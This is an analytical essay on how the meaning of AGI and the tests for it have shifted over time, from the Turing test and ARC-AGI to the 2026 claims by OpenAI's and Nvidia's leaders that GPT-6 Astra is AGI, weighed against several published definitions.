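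In the 1996 newspaper story, the forecaster Paul Saffo was already looking for the next test. He asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested the board game Go or filling in a tax form without being audited. In *The Future of AI: A Manifesto* (2005), McCarthy wrote that human-level AI could not be defined directly. He named master-level Go and learning science from the Internet as things machines could not do.

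DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. McCarthy, who died in 2011, could have denied that AlphaGo was human-level AI without contradicting himself. He had listed Go as something machines could not do, but had not said that a machine that could do it would have human-level AI. Learning science from the Internet is a much broader ability. Large language models get much of their scientific knowledge from online text, so they have at least come a long way toward it.

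### The Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that the meaning of words would change enough by the end of the century that people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted" (quoted in The New Atlantis). He also predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling a machine from a human after five minutes of questioning.

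In the opening chapter of the 2007 AGI book, Pennachin and Goertzel called the Turing test "a sufficient but not necessary criterion" for AGI, meaning that a machine that passed would have AGI, but one that failed might still have it. They acknowledged that some theorists disagreed, citing Searle's "Chinese Room", a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese answers by following rules. Those theorists rejected the test long before any machine passed it, so their objection was not a case of moving the goalposts.

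Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen describe their version of the test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge held two typed conversations at the same time, one with a person and one with a program. After five minutes, the judge decided which was the person. The judges were university students and people recruited online. If they could not tell the difference, they would mistake the program for the person about half the time.

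| Program | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a particular kind of person | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, given the same instructions | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without those instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without those instructions | 21% |

GPT-4.5 did far better than Turing had predicted, since the judges facing its human persona were right only 27 percent of the time. Whether it met the 2007 criterion is less clear, because Pennachin and Goertzel described the test only loosely and gave no time limit. One stricter version, for the $100,000 Loebner Prize, would have required a program to fool half the judges in a 30-minute conversation and also interpret sound and images, according to MIRI.

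There are good reasons to want a stricter Turing test. Judges mistook ELIZA for the human almost a quarter of the time, so five minutes of chat can't be a reliable measure of intelligence. Instructions to adopt a persona also doubled GPT-4.5's success rate by changing how it wrote, without giving it any new abilities.

Still, someone who called the test sufficient in 2007 should explain why passing it is no longer sufficient. They could say they meant a longer test, or that they were wrong. In September 2026, Goertzel told Musser that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, still lacked a creative spark. That may be true, but it is much harder to check than whether a model passes a Turing test.

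### Chollet's definition and three versions of ARC-AGI

Before building a test of intelligence, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defined it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. If two students with the same prior knowledge of chemistry both score 90 on an exam, one after a weekend of study and the other after two years, they are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

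Chollet then published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, as a first attempt at measuring this. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes each puzzle as a few pairs of grids, usually about three, with up to 30 rows and 30 columns. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet later renamed the benchmark ARC-AGI to avoid confusion with others, which had the side effect of suggesting that a high score means AGI.

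The second version, released in 2025, had harder grid puzzles. The third, from 2026, consists of simple games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it.

| Version | Early scores | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020); 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (best 2025 competition entry) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, 2026) | 100% |

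Each version of the ARC-AGI test seemed nearly impossible for AI at first, but scores soon rose. On the first version, OpenAI's o3 model jumped to 75.7 percent in December 2024, and to 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. The scores are not all comparable, since the 2025 competition entry spent only 20 cents per task. The early scores for the first version come from Chollet, as quoted by Willison (2024). The other early scores come from R&D World and ARC Prize, which runs the benchmarks, and the November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

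ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's score on the third version depended heavily on the setup. In the standard setup, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and it scored 62.7 percent at a cost of about $26,000. In the other setup, OpenAI's own software preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations, and the model scored 99.9 percent for about $19,000.

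Astra's score depended heavily on the setup. In OpenAI's setup, it scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Many people compared Astra's 99.9 percent in that setup with the 7.8 percent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but Sol had used the standard setup. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

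OpenAI had objected to the standard setup five weeks before Astra's results came out, arguing in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that agents do best when they can remember what they have done. The argument is reasonable, since human players also remember what they were thinking a few moves ago, but OpenAI was also asking for different test conditions after a disappointing score. ARC Prize decided to publish both results, clearly labeled, so readers can see how much of the improvement comes from the change in conditions.

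ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but the definition doesn't specify which kind of efficiency counts. Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, so by that measure it was more efficient than people. But people use very little energy. ARC Prize estimated that the electricity needed to power a player's brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

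When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-maximum score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It repeated this after Astra's result, noting that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agreed that the score was impressive but not proof of AGI. ARC Prize has a good defense against the charge of moving the goalposts, because it gave its warning in advance and has kept Chollet's focus on efficient learning even though it has replaced the test.

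The next version could weaken that defense. In December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI would have arrived when people could no longer come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself. Few ordinary humans would find a test of AI research easy, so a benchmark based on one might be useful but would no longer measure the gap Chollet described.

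### Experiments on the AI effect

The historical cases cover only what a few prominent people said, so they cannot show whether news about AI causes people in general to change their standards. The psychologists Santoro and Monin tested something close to this in *The AI Effect* (2023), using five studies with a total of 5,111 participants. They had noticed that people discussing AlphaGo often seemed defensive and turned the conversation to what AI still could not do.

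*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) describes a study of 20 human attributes. Ten were shared with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten were distinctively human, such as having a sense of humor, being moral and having relationships. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the public saw the two groups differently. In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human.

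Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential. Telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. Ratings of the shared attributes, such as logic, did not fall, although the researchers had expected them to.

This only partly supports Tesler's remark. He was talking about people who say that whatever a machine can do isn't intelligence, while the participants were rating what is essential to being *human*. They gave more weight to love and humor without taking any away from logic. The experiments also took place before ChatGPT was widely known, when language was a less obvious strength of AI than it is now.

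### Moving the bar up and down

The meaning of AGI has also changed. Goertzel and other early users of the term expected AGI to come first and superintelligence later. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". The two ideas have since partly merged. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who say "AGI" mean what he would call superintelligence, or are really asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul.

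One reason for this, which may have little to do with bias, is that AI abilities are very uneven, as GPT-5's scores on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues show. If AGI means matching people at *everything*, a machine does not qualify until its weakest ability reaches the human level, and by then its strongest abilities may be far beyond that level. A definition that sets the bar at human-level performance can therefore end up requiring something close to superintelligence.

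Companies are accused of lowering the bar instead. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the line between human and machine after every advance to keep them apart, whereas the leading AI companies are now trying to erase it. The reported talk at OpenAI of declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent invites that accusation. When OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive said in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither gave a definition or a threshold, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The accusation is hard to prove without a stated standard to compare with the old one.

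### When a revision is fair

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defended some goalpost moving in December 2025, though he accepted that complaints about it are often fair. He said AI developers had made great progress on problems he once thought were the main obstacles to AGI, such as reasoning, but their systems still could not do most knowledge work. He thought it was reasonable to conclude that there is more to intelligence and to work than people had realized.

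The weakness of this argument is that someone could repeat it after every success. It is stronger when the person making it can say exactly what is still missing.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued in June 2026 that a vague target looks vaguer as one gets closer. McCarthy's example of Mount Everest illustrates the idea. Anyone can point to the mountain from a distance, but a person on the lower slopes may not be able to say which rocks belong to it. In 1997 no machine was close to meeting any definition of AGI, so it made little practical difference which one people had in mind. Once a system meets some definitions but not others, people who thought they agreed find that they meant different things, and to outsiders this can look as if somebody has moved the goalposts.

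Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's 2013 post that he expected to change his definition of AGI within 20 years, as AGI drew nearer. He explained that if he had been an AI scientist in the 1960s, he might have thought a car that drove as well as Google's was a sign of AGI. But Google had used what he called "cheats", such as mapping almost every road in the country beforehand. As with Deep Blue, engineers had found a way to do the task without general intelligence.

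A revision is easier to defend if the reason for it would hold even if no machine had passed the old test. McDermott's complaint that Deep Blue was narrow would have been just as valid if it had lost. It also helps to admit that the old prediction was wrong, as Hofstadter did, and to specify what future result would count. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage specified one by listing ten tasks and agreeing that an AI that completed at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

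Hofstadter's new standard was less clear. In 1996 he said that music and literature, unlike chess, require a soul, and that it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer produced them at an artistic level. He didn't say whether he would then accept that the computer could think.

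## Claims that AGI has already arrived

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* announced AGI before OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive did. Published in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, it argued that the language models of the day had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, wrote it with Peter Norvig, who had been Google's director of research before moving to Stanford.

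### The 2023 case for AGI

Their argument has four steps.

1. A narrow system does one task, or a fixed set of tasks, that its engineers chose and trained it to do. Training it on several tasks at once does not make it general, because the engineers still chose them all.
2. A general system can also do tasks that its designers never thought of.
3. Language models can do this. They cover any topic that people write about online, many kinds of task, images and sound as well as text, and dozens of languages. They can also pick up a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, an ability that researchers call in-context learning.
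4. Their remaining flaws, such as invented court cases and simple arithmetic mistakes, concern how well they do things and not how many things they can do.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave in-context learning special weight because it extends a model's range from tasks in its training data to any task that someone can describe. One of their examples is a request for "equiantonyms", which the prompt defines as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. ("Wet" and "dry" would be a correct answer.)

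They compared the models with ENIAC, a machine from 1945 that people now recognize as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable by later standards. The comparison supports step 4, since a bad computer is still a computer. It gives weaker support to step 3. Computer scientists have an exact definition of a general computer, which is one that can run any program another computer can, given enough time and memory. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, noted that Turing had this concept of universality for computation but may not have applied it to intelligence. Nobody has similarly proved that a language model could do any cognitive task if it ran for long enough, so the only way to establish its generality is to try it on tasks.

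Agüera y Arcas and Norvig devoted much of the essay to why most commentators disagreed. They suggested four reasons: healthy skepticism about tests, commitment to a rival theory of AI, a belief that humans are special, and worry about the economic consequences.

Only some of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's points answer the critics. They largely agree with the critics about tests, accepting that models could pass the qualifying exams for lawyers and doctors without being fit to practice. They do have an argument against rival theories. A critic who says that AGI must manipulate symbols could be adding a requirement about how the machine is built, which they reject because a good test should be enough. Or the critic could be predicting that other designs will fail, in which case a successful machine would prove the critic wrong. They also argue that consciousness does not belong in the definition,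 since nobody can measure it and it would not change how well a system does any task. Their economic explanation addresses only the critics' motives. People who fear for their jobs may still be right that a model isn't AGI, and Agüera y Arcas, a Google executive, also has an interest in the question.

### Marcus's reply

A week later, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) and the computer scientist Ernie Davis disputed step 3, the essay's claim that models were competent at nearly any task that people can do in words and that has a measurable result. They replied that models could not competently write factual prose, understand a full-length book or cross-examine a hostile witness, and that one author's nine-year-old child was better than the models at multiplying five-digit numbers.

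The essay was open to criticism because it claimed that AI models were competent at almost everything while admitting that they made simple arithmetic mistakes. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem that autumn by rating ChatGPT as general but only "Emerging".

Later models overcame many such failures. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how Marcus published a set of easy problems in 2020 that GPT-2 had failed. GPT-3 solved most of them, so he published 15 more, and GPT-4 solved most of those. This is a good reason not to treat a current failure as permanent. But later progress doesn't support the essay's claim that AGI was "already here" in 2023, which depends on what models could do that year.

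Marcus and Davis also argued that having many unplanned uses does not make a system intelligent. Engineers designed graphics chips for video games and later found many other uses for them, but nobody calls the chips AGI. They said the essay had lowered the standard for AGI, and reported that Shane Legg, who had suggested the term, agreed.

Agüera y Arcas still thinks AGI has arrived. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser in September 2026. To predict the next word of any text, a model has to learn a great deal about the world as well as grammar, so he thinks that mastering language brings other abilities with it. People with brain damage can lose their language and still do math or play chess, but he argues that language models don't separate these abilities so cleanly. He also argues that models can use other software where they are weak.

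Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent machine would not need to read the entire Internet. It would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet it would learn and reason much better. This standard requires efficiency, as Chollet's definition does, but it also requires something no human could do. Goertzel complained that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster. If AGI means matching people, that comes close to meeting the definition, so his objection has to rest on his other complaint, that Astra lacked creativity.

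### The 2026 *Nature* comment

In February 2026, four scholars from UC San Diego made a similar case in the journal *Nature*. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, Mikhail Belkin a computer scientist, Leon Bergen a linguist, and David Danks works on data science and philosophy. They started from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, then rejected several further requirements. Johnson, in the university's account of the comment, and Daily Nous give their reasons:

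- *Perfection.* Few people have perfect knowledge even of their own specialty, and people also have false memories.
- *Mastery of every task.* No individual human has it.
- *Human likeness.* The brain is only one way to build an intelligent system.
- *Superintelligence.* Humans don't have it and are still generally intelligent.
- *A body.* The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and was no less intelligent for it.
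- *Goals of its own.* An oracle that answered every question correctly, but only when asked, would still be intelligent.
- *Fast learning.* A chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed a single year.

Chen and colleagues then judged models by their behavior, as people judge each other. They sorted the evidence into three tiers: basic literacy and ordinary conversation; expert work, such as gold-medal performance at academic olympiads; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They concluded that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and pointed out that few humans reach the third.

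Daniel Story, in the discussion at Daily Nous, objected that the comment defines AGI by what humans can do and then dismisses the demand for a body as biased toward humans. If controlling a body is something human minds do, a disembodied system could be intelligent without being AGI in the comment's own sense. The word "almost" in Chen and colleagues' definition weakens this objection, since a system could lack motor control and still do almost everything else. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes another shift, from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

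The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised an older objection in the same discussion. In principle, a gigantic table with a good reply to every possible input could pass any typed test, but nobody would call the table intelligent. He concluded that it matters how a system produces its answers. He wrote that a glance is normally enough to recognize fruit in a grocery store, but not if you know that people have been making convincing fakes. This is a sound objection to treating the right output as proof of intelligence, but it matters less to an employer or a regulator, who may only need to know what a system can do.

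One of the replies published in *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), argued that people infer intelligence in each other because they have no other explanation for the behavior, whereas everyone knows that language models work by predicting the next token, or piece of text. On this view, to establish AGI, someone would have to show that this mechanism cannot fully account for what a model does. That standard is too strict, because if neuroscientists one day fully explained the brain, human behavior would stop being evidence of intelligence as well. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) had already argued that people who dismiss models as "just next-token predictors" need to justify the word "just".

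Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote another reply, which they expanded online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that AGI originally meant reliable, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which benchmarks do not measure well. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups often gave the same ratings, but they differed in a way that matters in practice. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still answered confidently.

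Their dismissal of AI mathematics looks weaker now. They wrote that models had solved some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős partly because they were obscure problems. In September, according to AGI Society, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a well-known question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model generated the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalize and verify it.

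### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to Siegler, Greg Brockman told a press briefing that day that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" and that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected that in a couple of years people would date AGI to about that time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

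Brockman had been slightly more direct in Thompson's (2026) *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, as quoted by AGI Society. He was vague about which model had reached AGI. According to a Chinese summary of the interview by Bu Shuqing of Wallstreetcn, he thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

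Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) reported the news alongside the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, but Brockman did not specify any definition in his statement. Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

Jensen Huang was blunter, posting "AGI has arrived" on X on September 6. The rest of his short post, quoted in full in Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026), says that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, that the path from ChatGPT to Astra took four years, and that another 400,000 chips are coming next. It contains no definition or test of AGI. Huang had also declared AGI in March, when he defined it as the ability to create a $1 billion company, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen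 Huang has declared* (2026). The technology analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that whether Astra could meet that standard was still "a hypothetical".

Marcus accused Huang of offering "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He took AGI to mean matching *all* human cognitive abilities, which the charter does not require. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that the evidence cannot support the claim that Astra is AGI because AGI has no stable definition. Her objection applies equally to confident claims that Astra is *not* AGI.

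### Astra against the proposed tests

Since neither executive had named a test, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, checked Astra against the tests researchers had proposed. It found that none of them is generally accepted and that Astra had not been tested on many of them. For the Turing test, it had to rely on results from earlier GPT models.

The available scores are uneven. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary software. But it scored 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which covers work at a computer's command line, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. These figures do not show how a person would have done, so a score of 41 percent could be worse than a typical office worker's or much better.

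AGI Society also included the ten tasks chosen by Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI. The tasks come from a bet they made at the end of 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that Marcus would give $2,000 to charity if AI could do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, and that Brundage would give $20,000 if it could not. At those odds, the bet is worthwhile for Brundage only if the chance of success, p, satisfies

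2,000 × p > 20,000 × (1 − p)

which means that p must be above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

The ten tasks include mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a movie, and writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums thread, quotes Marcus as writing when Astra came out that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of them.

The list sets a higher standard than ordinary human ability. A reader of Marcus and Brundage pointed out that tasks 7, 8 and 9 call for work at the level of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar and a Nobel Prize. An AI that did the other seven perfectly would still fall one short of eight, and so would nearly every human. Marcus had combined criteria from two earlier essays, which covered both AGI and intelligence on a par with leading humans. Forrester accused independent critics of moving the goalposts by using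 such tasks, but Marcus had published this list almost two years before Astra.

The economist Basil Halperin instead looks to interest rates for signs of AGI. He told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about one point to real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. If investors believed forecasts of 10 percent growth, real rates would be near 10 percent. They are far below that, and Halperin saw little change after Astra's release. This is a reasonable test of whether investors expect AI to transform the economy, but a general system that few companies used might not affect rates.

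### Astra judged by five definitions

Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2, are among the strongest models the public can use, and more is on record about Astra. The verdicts in this table are the author's own.

| Definition | Evidence in favor | Missing evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2007 AGI book | Solves unfamiliar games without instructions | Whether it keeps improving over weeks or months | Mostly met |
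| Nilsson's employment test | Does many kinds of desk work | Results for whole jobs, including manual ones | Not met |
| OpenAI's charter | Operates ordinary software by itself | Comparisons with paid workers in most kinds of work | Not shown |
| "Competent AGI" in DeepMind's levels | Expert mathematics; fewer moves than the median person on most ARC-AGI-3 levels | A standard set of cognitive tasks, with scores for skilled adults | Probably met |
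| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay | Handles tasks that its designers did not choose | A test of competence at nearly every information task | Met |

Of the five abilities in the 2007 book, only getting better at new types of problem with experience is in doubt. Astra learns within a task, but its ARC-AGI-3 score was much lower without software that preserved its reasoning between requests, and GPT-5 had scored zero for storing new memories. The book does not say how long the learning has to last. If it has to last from one day to the next, the verdict drops to "not shown".

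Nilsson's list includes manual jobs that a model cannot do through a computer. His test allows robots to contribute, but nobody has worked out what fraction of the listed jobs today's machines could do together. Even if OpenAI's charter covers only desk work, Astra's benchmark scores don't measure what share of that paid work it can do. OpenAI could also count its internal models toward the charter's "systems", but AGI Society warns that Astra can't necessarily do everything that several systems can do together.

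"Competent AGI" requires competence at only *most* cognitive tasks, so a few failures of the kind Walsh expects would not disqualify a system. But a system that otherwise qualifies could fall short if the list of tasks included many that depend on lasting memory or long unsupervised work.

Brockman suggested that Astra might mark AGI's arrival, and Huang said that it did. For either to be right, Astra has to meet a definition that earlier models did not. The 2023 essay's definition doesn't qualify, because ChatGPT already met it. The charter's definition could qualify, but evidence that Astra meets it is missing. "Competent AGI" fits their claims best, though Brockman and Huang would still have to show that Astra met it before GPT-5.6 or a rival company's model did.
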